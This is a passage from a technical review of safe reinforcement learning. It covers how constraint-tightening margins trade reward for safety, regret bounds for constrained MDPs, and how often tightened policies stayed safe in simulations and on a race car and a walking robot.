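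A designer with a GP and enough computing power can apply both tests and accept a policy that passes either. A penalty with the proven weight is valid whenever the GP's intervals contain f*. The sampled constraints also need at least one sample close to f*. If each of these two conditions fails with probability at most δ, every policy accepted this way is safe with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the same guarantee Vignola and colleagues give for sampling alone.

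## What does the margin cost in reward, and can further learning recover it?

A margin that is too large can leave the agent with no policy to run. Suppose the threshold d is 10 and the safest policy that the designer knows has an expected cost of 6 under every dynamics that prior knowledge allows. Its slack is Γ = 4, where Γ no longer denotes a conformal bound. The policy easily satisfies the tightened constraint with a margin of 1 but violates it with a margin of 5, in which case the agent may have no other policy to deploy.

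Vignola and colleagues avoid this by choosing ζ so that Δ is below Γ. In the earlier example with 50 steps and four coordinates, Δ is 50,000·ζ, so a slack of 4 requires ζ to be below 0.08 millimetres.

A margin computed from data is largest at the start, when the agent has little data. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) therefore has the agent run the known policy at first, without using the model to check that it is safe. The agent considers other policies only once the model's pessimistic estimate of the known policy's cost has fallen below the midpoint between its true cost and the threshold, which is 8 in this example.

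### Why someone has to supply a safe policy

An agent with no data may be unable to guarantee that its first action is safe. Suppose a machine has two buttons. On half of these machines the left button has a cost of 100 and the right button has none, and on the other half the costs are swapped. The agent can't tell which kind it has. Either button is unsafe on one kind of machine, and choosing by coin flip has an expected cost of 50 on both. One press would reveal which kind it is, but that press has to be safe too. In *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) justify assuming a known safe policy in the same way, since the agent starts with no information about the system.

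The policy may come from a simulator, from recordings of an existing controller, or from supervised tests. For tasks with camera images, *ACTSAFE* gave the agent 200,000 warm-up steps in which constraint violations did not count. This moves the risk to a setting where people can control it, but does not eliminate it.

### How much reward the margin can cost

Let π* be the best policy that satisfies the original constraint, and suppose it costs exactly d. Let π_0 be a safe policy that costs d − Γ. Before each episode, the agent flips a biased coin and runs π_0 with probability q and π* otherwise. The expected cost is

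(1 − q)·d + q·(d − Γ) = d − q·Γ

With q = Δ/Γ this equals d − Δ, so the mixture meets the tightened constraint. It loses a fraction q of the difference in reward between the two policies. The best policy under the tightened constraint does at least as well, so

reward lost ≤ (Δ/Γ) · (reward of π* − reward of π_0)

For Γ = 4, Δ = 1 and a reward gap of 100, the loss is at most 25. The loss is often smaller because some policy with a cost of 9 may earn almost as much as π*.

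This calculation uses true costs, but the agent applies the constraint in its model, which may overestimate the mixture's cost by up to Δ. The mixture is therefore guaranteed to satisfy the tightened constraint only if its true cost is at most d − 2Δ. Meeting this limit doubles q to one half and the possible loss of reward to 50. The model's reward estimates may also be wrong. If their error is at most Δ_r for every policy, choosing the policy with the highest modelled reward can reduce the true reward by up to another 2Δ_r.

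There is no comparable bound for state-wise constraints, because randomizing between a safe policy and an unsafe one still allows collisions. Suppose a robot 0.8 metres wide has to pass through a doorway 1 metre wide, which leaves 10 centimetres on each side. A margin of 9 centimetres barely reduces its reward, but with a margin of 11 centimetres it can't use the doorway or reach any of the rooms behind it.

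### Why maximising reward may not shrink the margin

Data can win back some of this reward. A measurement where the Gaussian process (GP) is very uncertain provides a lot of information, and the maximum information gain γ limits the total. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, turn this into a count for a robot that knows its dynamics but has to learn a constraint. If the kernel is at most 1 and the agent measures only where the GP's interval is at least ε wide, the number of measurements n satisfies

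n ≤ 8·β²·γ / (ε² · ln(1 + 1/σ_w²))

For common kernels, β and γ grow slowly enough for n to be finite. If β and γ stayed constant, halving ε would take four times as many measurements.

The agent still has to collect data where its model is uncertain. Suppose the robot car knows a route across the clean floor that earns a reward of 60. A route across the dusty patch would earn 100 and is actually safe, but its pessimistic cost is above the threshold. A third route, along the edge of the patch, is certified and earns 50. An agent that maximises reward takes the clean route in every episode and learns only about the clean floor. One drive along the edge would earn 10 less than the clean route, but it might provide the data needed to certify the dusty route, which would earn 40 more than the clean route in every episode.

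Reinforcement learning usually handles unexplored options optimistically, by choosing the policy that could plausibly earn the most. Here that policy is forbidden, and optimism doesn't favor the edge route if that route's reward is already well known. As and colleagues point out that methods aimed at reward do not address the need to enlarge the set of certified policies.

### Expanding the safe set first

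ACTSAFE explores in two stages. In the first it ignores the task's reward. Among the policies in its safe set, it runs the one whose predicted trajectory has the largest total GP standard deviation, using whichever plausible model makes that total largest. After each episode it updates the GP and adds a policy π to the safe set if the set already contains some π′ with

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

P(π′) is the highest cost of π′ under any plausible model. D(π, π′) bounds how much the expected cost can change when the agent switches from π′ to π. After a fixed number of episodes, the second stage begins and the agent maximises reward.

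The set never grows without slack, and even with slack the steps can be very small. Suppose T = 50, C_max = 1, σ_w = 0.1, and the cost and the dynamics have Lipschitz constants of 1. If the actions of two policies differ by at most h, D can be as large as 50·(h + 500h), or about 25,000·h. With a slack of 4, h can then be at most 0.00016. Changing an action by 0.1 would take more than 600 expansions, even if each new policy also had a slack of 4.

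As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode satisfies the constraint and the final policy is within ε of the best policy that H expansions could reach. The number of exploration episodes sufficient for this guarantee grows with (H + 1)·T⁶·γ·β⁴/ε². For the example above with four coordinates, a GP prior standard deviation of 1, rewards of at most 1 per step, β = 8.1, γ = 20 and ε = 1, that number is about 10¹⁷ even for H = 0. The theorem therefore shows that exploration ends, but a designer can't use it to decide when to stop. As and colleagues explored for ten episodes in their pendulum and cart-pole experiments.

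### Exploring only as much as necessary

Vignola and colleagues let the agent pursue reward from the first episode, but its policy must also pass through enough uncertainty:

E_μ Σ_t ‖σ(x_t, a_t)‖ ≥ u

where E_μ averages over trajectories of the GP's mean prediction. If the safe policy with the highest modelled reward already meets this condition, the agent runs it and exploration costs nothing. Otherwise the agent gives up some modelled reward to learn more. When no safe policy meets the condition, exploration ends and the agent keeps the safe policy with the highest modelled reward.

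The threshold u comes from the overlap bound. With β·‖σ‖ as the model error, a policy's modelled reward or cost is wrong by at most T·G·β/σ_w times its total uncertainty, where G is the largest reward or cost of a single step. Vignola and colleagues set

u = ε·σ_w / (2·G·T·β)

Once every safe policy has a total uncertainty below u, the mean model predicts the reward of each to within ε/2. The safe policy with the highest predicted reward then earns at most ε less than the best safe policy. For ε = 1 and G = 1 in the example above, u is 0.00012, or a total of about a tenth of a millimetre over 50 steps.

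Their theorem guarantees that exploration ends after on the order of γ³/ε² episodes. The final policy is then within ε of the best policy whose true cost is at most d − ξ, where ξ is slightly more than ε + Δ, subject to a condition on which policies the agent can reach. With d = 10, Δ = 1 and ε = 1, the final policy is compared with policies that cost less than about 8. By the end of exploration, such a policy costs at most 9 in every sampled model, so it satisfies the tightened constraint. More data can reduce ε but not Δ, so further learning can't recover the reward lost because of Δ.

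### Exploring without resets

Both methods work in episodes, so someone has to return the machine to its starting position after each one. *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement for model predictive control (MPC) with state-wise constraints. The agent starts in a known safe set of states, such as hovering for a drone. Each plan must satisfy the constraints and end in the safe set under every plausible model. Under at least one of those models, the plan must also reach a state where the uncertainty is at least ε_d.

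The real machine may miss that state, because the model that predicted it may be wrong. The agent still learns something. Suppose the uncertainty were below a smaller value ε_c at every step of the real trajectory. By the tube recursion, with noise of at most w̄, the real and planned states would then differ after h steps by at most

(ε_c + w̄)·(1 + L + … + L^(h−1))

If they differ by more, the uncertainty must have exceeded ε_c somewhere, and the agent has measured the dynamics there. If they differ by less, the machine has come close to the target, where the uncertainty is also above ε_c if ε_d is large enough. For L = 1.1, 20 steps, no noise, ε_c = 0.001 and an uncertainty that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, ε_d has to be at least 0.058. Noise of 0.001 raises this minimum to 0.116, so noise limits how precisely the method can learn the dynamics.

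The counting argument again shows that exploration ends after finitely many plans. Prajapat and colleagues also give SageDynX, a version that learns only what the task requires. It compares the highest reward possible under any plausible model with a lower bound on the reward of the best certified policy, and stops once the two are close. It also replans as soon as it has new data. The agent must always have a safe way back to the safe set, but it doesn't have to return between plans. SageDynX's guarantee assumes that the agent already knows the dynamics inside the safe set accurately.

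### Safe policies the agent can't reach

Suppose a car has a known safe path to the left of an obstacle, but passing on the right would be faster and also safe. If the path shifts to the right a little at a time, some of the paths in between go through the obstacle, so exploration by small safe changes never reaches the faster path.

For this reason, the theorem of Vignola and colleagues covers only policies connected to the initial safe ones by a continuous path of policies whose cost is at most d − ξ. Prajapat and colleagues have a similar condition for MPC. Under such a condition, a slightly larger margin can greatly reduce the achievable reward. If the highest-cost policy on the only path to a better region has a cost of 8.5, the region can be reached with ξ = 1 but not with ξ = 2, even if the policies inside it have a cost of only 3.

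The agent may still find policies outside the connected set. In practice, ACTSAFE replaces its safe set with all policies whose cost is at most d under every plausible model. As et al. describe this set as smaller than the original, but it can contain policies far from any known one. For example, if the kernel treats the floor on both sides of the obstacle as similar, the agent may be able to certify a path on the right using data from the left.

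*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) studies how far exploration can go under state-wise constraints and dynamics without noise. It defines a feasible zone as a set of state-action pairs from which the agent can remain safe forever, whichever of the possible next states occurs. The method finds the largest zone it can certify with the current model, measures every pair in that zone, and uses a Lipschitz constant to rule out possible next states for pairs outside it. It then repeats these steps with the updated model. The zone never shrinks and the model never becomes less certain. With finitely many states and actions, both eventually stop changing, at a point the paper calls the equilibrium.

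They also prove that the zone can't grow unless data from inside it rule out some possibilities outside it, which is why every method of this kind assumes some form of continuity. For example, suppose neighbouring states on a grid are 0.1 apart and L is 1.5. If the agent knows what an action does in one state, it can predict the result in the neighbouring state to within 0.15. It can certify the new state if everything within 0.15 of the known result is safe. If a designer cautiously sets L to 3, the agent needs 0.3 of clearance, so the zone may stop growing earlier.

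The final zone can therefore be smaller than the one an agent with perfect knowledge would use. Finding the least uncertain model exactly is also NP-hard, so Yang and colleagues use an approximation in practice.

### What a coin flip makes possible

Under an expected-cost constraint, choosing policies at random lets the agent move between disconnected policies. Suppose the agent runs the known policy, which has a cost of 6, with probability 10/11 and any other policy with probability 1/11. Even if the other policy incurs the largest possible cost of 50, the expected cost is (10 × 6 + 50)/11 = 10, which meets the threshold. The car may therefore try the right-hand side of the obstacle without testing anything in between.

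This is more a weakness of expected-cost constraints than a practical method, since few engineers would accept it on a machine that can injure someone. Vignola and colleagues exclude it by considering only deterministic policies. But algorithms for finite state spaces normally use randomised policies, and Liu and colleagues need no condition on connecting paths.

### Zero violation in finite state spaces

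Researchers measure the reward lost during learning by the regret. If π_k is the policy in episode k and J_r is the expected reward of an episode, the regret over K episodes is

Reg(K) = Σ_k [ J_r(π*, f*) − J_r(π_k, f*) ]

Regret of order √K means that the average loss per episode falls like 1/√K. The mixing bound suggests why this rate is natural, since statistical errors, and therefore margins, typically shrink like 1/√k. For Γ = 4, a reward gap of 100 and Δ = 1/√k in episode k, the loss in that episode is at most 25/√k. Over 10,000 episodes this bound adds up to about 5,000, or 0.5 per episode. The regret bound in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) also has a separate term for the reward lost to a stricter threshold.

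Liu and colleagues' algorithm, OptPess-LP, achieves regret of order √K with no violation in any episode, with probability at least 1 − δ. Like CAP, it adds a margin to every estimated cost, and this margin shrinks as the number of visits grows. It also adds a bonus to every estimated reward that is 1 + 4T/Γ times as large as the margin, or 51 times for T = 50 and Γ = 4. The bonus has to be this large because the certified set may not contain π*. The set does contain a mixture of π* and the known policy, and the bonus raises that mixture's estimated reward to at least the true reward of π*. The agent therefore explores places it would not reach by maximising the estimated reward alone.

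Later algorithms reduced the margin added to the estimated cost. *DOPE* (2021) improved the regret bound by a factor of √S, where S is the number of states. Yu and colleagues noticed that *DOPE*'s margin can increase as data arrive, which its proof doesn't allow. They fixed this with a slightly larger margin that depends only on the number of visits.

DOPE+ removes another factor of √T. *DOPE* allows for a future cost that could vary by as much as T at every step. But the variances of the steps add up to at most about T² over a T-step episode, so they average at most about T per step, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about √T.

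The table compares the bounds for 50 steps, 64 states, four actions, Γ = 4, and rewards and costs of at most 1 per step. It leaves out constants and logarithms. The last column gives the number of episodes after which the leading term falls below 50·K, the largest possible regret.

| Algorithm | Leading term of the regret | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP (Liu and colleagues) | T³/Γ · √(S³AK) | 410 billion |
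| *DOPE* | T³/Γ · √(S²AK) | 6.4 billion |
| DOPE+ (Yu and colleagues) | T^2.5/Γ · √(S²AK) | 128 million |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | T^1.5 · √(SAK) | 12,800 |

The improvement may take a long time to appear. After n visits, the charge in DOPE+ includes a term of at least 10,000·T²·S²/n. In this example, that term alone exceeds 50, the largest possible cost of an episode, until n reaches two billion.

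Halving the slack doubles the leading term of all three upper bounds. It also lengthens the opening phase, in which OptPess-LP runs only the known policy. The proven maximum length of this phase grows like 1/Γ for a slack above 1 and like 1/Γ² below that. A designer who can choose between safe policies may therefore do better to start with a cautious one, even if it earns less. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) analyses an agent that looks for a starting policy with more slack while keeping every episode within the constraint. Raising the slack from 1 to 4 would divide the leading terms in the table by four.

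### When no safe policy is known

If the agent knows only that a policy with slack Γ exists, Liu and colleagues no longer guarantee zero violation. Their second algorithm subtracts a margin from the cost limit d that shrinks roughly like 1/√k, where k is the episode number, and the total violation stays below a constant regardless of the number of episodes. But this total lets cautious episodes offset unsafe ones. If d = 10, two episodes with expected costs of 14 and 6 together count as no violation.

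*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) counts every violation in full and keeps the total constant up to logarithmic factors by using a margin that shrinks only as k^(−1/6). Summing these margins over K episodes gives regret of order K^(5/6), as the mixing bound would suggest. For a million episodes, K^(5/6) is 100,000, compared with 1,000 for √K.

*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) covers constraints that apply at every step, and it also requires only that a safe policy exists. Its regret bound has one part that depends on how much the returns of safe policies vary and another that depends on how hard it is to rule out unsafe actions. The agent may have to take some unsafe actions to identify them, so the method limits violations but can't prevent them all.

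## Do policies with tightened constraints stay safe in simulation and on robots?

The margins in the theorems are usually too large to use, so experimenters use smaller ones. Policies with these smaller margins have mostly kept their average cost below the threshold, both in simulation and on two kinds of robot. Policies that relied on the model's mean prediction, or on an average over simulators, often exceeded the threshold, so allowing for model error helps. It is much less clear how often policies with margins fail, because most studies ran only three to ten trials per setting and plotted averages. Yarden As, a researcher at ETH Zurich, co-wrote all four main studies, so they are not independent replications.

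### Swinging up a pole

The cleanest comparison uses two simulated tasks. In one, a motor has to swing a pendulum upright without turning it too fast. In the other, a cart has to swing up a pole without straying too far from the centre of its track. Vignola and colleagues modelled both with Gaussian processes (GPs) and ran each method five times, changing only the random seed. When they imposed the constraint on every sampled model, the agent met it in every episode and earned close to the highest possible reward, but when they imposed it only on the mean prediction, the agent violated it in both tasks.

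Vignola and colleagues tested a different version of the algorithm from the one in the theorem. They sampled 30 models. With the values used earlier (B = 1, φ = 3, δ = 0.05), the theorem requires about 3,300 models for two state coordinates and 3.6 million for four, as in a cart-pole. The proven probability that 30 models include a close one is 2.7 per cent for two coordinates and 0.0025 per cent for four. They also chose the margin size by experiment. In the main runs, they drew a new model error at every step instead of following one model through the episode, so errors could partly cancel. The planner subtracted a fixed multiple of any excess cost from the reward, so it could choose a plan that violated the constraint if the reward was high enough.

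A separate test compared three ways of sampling the models and found little difference in reward. The final rewards were −190, −196 and −185 on the pendulum, and about −275 for all three methods on the cart-pole. Two of the methods had no violations. The third, which drew complete new models from the updated GP after each episode, had small violations on the cart-pole. Across the five seeds, the worst violation had a mean of 0.0254 and a standard deviation of 0.0568. For five non-negative numbers, the standard deviation can be √5 times the mean, as it is here, only if four of them are zero. A single seed therefore produced all the violations, the largest about 0.13 above a threshold of 1.5. Violations in one seed out of five are too little evidence to rank the three methods.

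Two years earlier, As and colleagues had tested ACTSAFE on the same two tasks with a stricter definition of a violation. On the pendulum, the cost was the amount by which the speed exceeded 6, and the threshold was zero, so even one step above 6 counted as a violation. ACTSAFE incurred no cost in either task during ten episodes of exploration. OPAX, an exploration method with no safety constraint, and a variant of ACTSAFE that planned with the mean model both incurred costs. ACTSAFE ended with a lower reward than both.

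With a threshold of zero, this is in effect a state-wise constraint, and the ACTSAFE theorem can't cover it. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise, which occasionally pushes the speed above any limit. Every policy then has a positive expected cost, and none meets a threshold of zero. (Vignola and colleagues give the pendulum's cost as the speed itself, with a threshold of 6. Taken literally, that would make the task impossible unless each time step lasted more than half a second, because the pendulum has to turn through at least π radians. They probably meant the same speed limit.)

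### What five clean runs can show

If a method fails with probability p on each run, the probability that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. After n runs without a failure, we can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only values of p that make this probability less than 0.05. So p could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large.

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
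|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Five seeds without a failure are thus compatible with a method that fails almost half the time, so more runs are needed to establish that a margin is large enough. But five runs per method can be good evidence that a margin improves safety. If all five runs without a margin fail and all five with a margin succeed, the chance of that split between two equally safe methods is at most 1 in 252. With three runs each, it is at most 1 in 20.

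Counting episodes instead of seeds would make n larger, but the episodes in one run share a model and its errors. If the model is wrong about the dusty patch, the robot car may fail in every episode that crosses it. Runs with different seeds are closer to independent, though in a simulator they usually share true dynamics.

Averages can also hide rare accidents, because researchers estimate a policy's expected cost from the mean of several runs. The policy discussed earlier has zero cost in 99 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 1,000 in the other. The five runs that Vignola and colleagues used to compare sampling methods would miss that accident 95 per cent of the time. The 50 runs that As and colleagues used for ACTSAFE's camera-based tasks would miss it 61 per cent of the time, and the 128 that Wendl and colleagues used for SOOPER would miss it 28 per cent.

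The conformal controller of Zhou and colleagues, described earlier, had a larger test. It had no failures in 100 cart-pole runs, which puts its failure rate in that simulation below about 3 per cent. It failed in two of 100 quadrotor runs, which is compatible with a failure rate between 0.2 and 7 per cent.

### On a real race car

Researchers have tested three of the methods on a small remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands per second. The car has to reach a goal behind some tyres, and the cost is mainly the kinetic energy it loses by hitting them. Delays in the motors and in the motion-capture system make the car hard to model, so Vignola and colleagues gave their model a sliding window of five past measurements and control inputs, 45 numbers in all.

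The experiment began with 25,000 recorded steps, about seven minutes of driving, from a safe but slow policy. The agent then learned on the car for 75 episodes, with three seeds and a cost threshold of d = 15, which allows light contact with the tyres. Its reward rose above that of the original policy while the average cost stayed below the threshold. A version that used only the mean of the cost estimates had higher costs.

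The model was an ensemble of five neural networks, so neither the GP theorems nor the sample count they give applies. The plotted cost is an average over the three seeds, so costs of 5, 5 and 30 would appear as 13.3, which looks safe. But one episode with a cost of 20 would not prove the policy unsafe, because the constraint limits only the expected cost.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on the car with five seeds. Starting from a prior policy trained in a simulator, the agent roughly doubled its reward while the average cost stayed within the limit throughout learning. In five more runs, which started from a prior policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps from the real car, the cost also stayed within the limit. Even if all ten runs were individually safe, the failure rate could be as high as 26 per cent.

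SOOPER also ran with neural networks here, so the weight from its safety proof did not apply directly. In a simulated cart-pole task, Wendl and colleagues found that larger weights made the agent meet the constraint more reliably but earn less reward.

SPiDR is a harder test of a safety margin because its policy trains entirely in simulation. As and colleagues compared it with ordinary domain randomisation, which averages over simulators without penalising their disagreement, and ran each policy five times on the real car. Both methods met the constraint in simulation. On the real car, SPiDR still met it, while domain randomisation exceeded it by a wide margin. SPiDR also earned more reward in this task because its slower policy stopped at the goal, while the domain randomisation policy often overshot.

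However, SPiDR's penalty weight was chosen partly from tests on the same car. Those tests covered weights of 0, 45, 55, 60 and 65, and a weight of 45 met the constraint and still performed well. The trials at 45 are therefore not an independent test of that choice.

### Where a uniform margin failed

As and colleagues also tried the simplest form of constraint tightening on the car. They left the cost unchanged and lowered the threshold during training, first to 7.5 and then to 0. Tightening reduced the cost on the real car, but the car was still unsafe with both thresholds.

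This result is consistent with the three-line argument. The argument did not apply at a threshold of 0, because the training algorithm never found a policy that met the constraint in simulation. At a threshold of 7.5, if the policy did meet the limit in simulation, the true gap must have been larger than the margin.

Training on more varied simulators did not prevent constraint violations either. In a simulated version of the task, As and colleagues widened the range of a throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policy trained with domain randomisation still violated the constraint. The policy trained on a simplified model of the car without tyre forces, but the test car had them, and varying the throttle setting cannot reproduce those forces.

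### On a walking robot

As and colleagues also tested SPiDR on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to follow commands to walk and turn. The robot incurred a cost of 1 at every step in which any joint was in the outer quarter of its range, since extreme joint positions can make the legs collide with each other. They trained policies with five seeds and ran each policy for ten trials with the same sequence of commands.

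SPiDR stayed within the limit on the real robot, while domain randomisation exceeded it despite having met it in simulation. Both lost about the same amount of reward when moved from simulation to the robot, so SPiDR's extra caution did not noticeably impair walking. The pattern of violations was the same when As and colleagues trained with a different learning algorithm, so the result is less likely to depend on the choice of algorithm.

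They also compared SPiDR with RAMU, an algorithm that trains in one simulator and assumes that transitions will turn out worse than predicted. RAMU followed the commands in only 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. The comparison, As and colleagues acknowledge, is somewhat unfair to RAMU, which might well have transferred better if it had also trained on varied simulators.

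The joint limit already included a margin, because a joint could enter the outer quarter of its range without reaching its physical stop. A small excess over the threshold would therefore not necessarily have damaged the robot. The result is good evidence that SPiDR transfers better than plain domain randomisation, but it does not measure how often the robot would damage itself or injure somebody.

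### When the true system is another simulator

A second simulator can stand in for the real machine. To test SPiDR this way, As and colleagues trained it in one simulator and ran it in another with different physical properties, such as friction, pole length or motor strength. With five seeds per task, SPiDR's average cost met the constraint on all six tasks, while domain randomisation and training in a single simulator violated it on all six. On the RaceCar task, where the test simulator included tyre forces that the training simulator left out, SPiDR met the constraint and every other method, including RAMU, violated it.

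With both simulators available, As and colleagues could check the error bound itself. They compared the gap between the true and modelled costs with the average penalty used to tighten the constraint. The penalty was larger on all six tasks, but only slightly on the humanoid walking task. This comparison is more informative than a low cost alone, since a policy can be safe by luck even when its margin is too small. However, it covers only the policies they trained, and the guarantee needs the bound to hold for any policy the optimiser might select.

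They also varied the number of simulators whose disagreement determines the charge. Eight or more were enough to keep the cost within the limit on all three tasks they tried, and using up to 32 added little training time. The theorem's bound for eight simulators, calculated earlier, is too loose to be usable, so the theorem does not explain why the charge worked on these tasks.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks with five seeds each. They reported the largest average cost at any point in training, so that averaging over the whole run would not hide a bad episode. SOOPER was the only method in the comparison that stayed below the cost threshold on every task. To do this it needed a safe prior policy, which they trained with SPiDR, so its safety in these tests depended on two tuned weights.

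SOOPER was also tested with one of the theorem's assumptions deliberately broken. The theorem requires Gaussian noise added to the next state, but this test added uniform noise of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1. The prior policies had trained without noise. SOOPER still met the constraint on all five tasks and lost little reward, so it can tolerate some violations of its assumptions, at least when the prior policy leaves enough safety margin.

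Vignola and colleagues ran the neural network version of their method 25 times on each of five simulated tasks. The average cost over these runs met the constraint in every episode, and the agent collected more reward than the other safe methods did. MBPO, a standard model-based algorithm that makes no allowance for model error, violated the constraint on some tasks.

The 25 runs came from five models trained on the same initial data set, with five runs of further learning for each. Runs that start from the same model probably tend to fail together. If all 25 were safe, the highest plausible failure rate would be 11 per cent if the runs were independent and 45 per cent if the five runs from each model counted as one. On the cart-pole task, five networks were enough to keep the agent safe. More networks kept it further from the threshold but slightly lowered its reward.

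### Learning from camera images

The gap between the proven margin and the one used in practice is probably largest in ACTSAFE's visual tasks. The agent sees camera images and has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the threshold is an expected cost of 25. At a cost of 1 per unsafe step, a policy can average 25 unsafe steps per episode and still count as safe, so a "safe" policy may still have collisions.

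For T = 1,000 and C_max = 1, the simple overlap margin is a million times e/σ_w, where e is the model's Euclidean error. To keep the margin below 25, e would have to be less than 1/40,000 of the noise level σ_w in every state. A tighter calculation raises this limit only to about 1/8,000. Instead of using this margin, As and colleagues added a penalty for disagreement between neural networks and chose its weight by experiment.

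With ten seeds, ACTSAFE had far fewer violations than three earlier algorithms on every task, and earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, the best of the three. In a second set of tasks, where the agent got little or no reward until it was close to success, it violated the constraint once. These figures leave out the 200,000 warm-up steps, which are 4 per cent of the training data. On a real robot, those 200 episodes could include the worst accidents.

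The margin is not the only reason for the lower number of violations. ACTSAFE also uses a logarithmic barrier, which makes the objective steeply worse as the cost approaches the threshold. When As and colleagues replaced the barrier with an augmented Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty in response to violations, the agent no longer stayed within the constraint throughout training, even though its cost estimate still included a margin for uncertainty. LAMBDA also uses an augmented Lagrangian, so some of ACTSAFE's advantage over it may come from the optimiser.

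In another experiment, a simulator replaced the unrestricted warm-up. The agent trained for 300,000 steps in one version of a navigation task, then moved to versions with different motor strength or floor damping. Over five seeds, agents without the barrier and the uncertainty penalty did not always stay safe after the move. The penalty made the move safer but sometimes lowered the reward.
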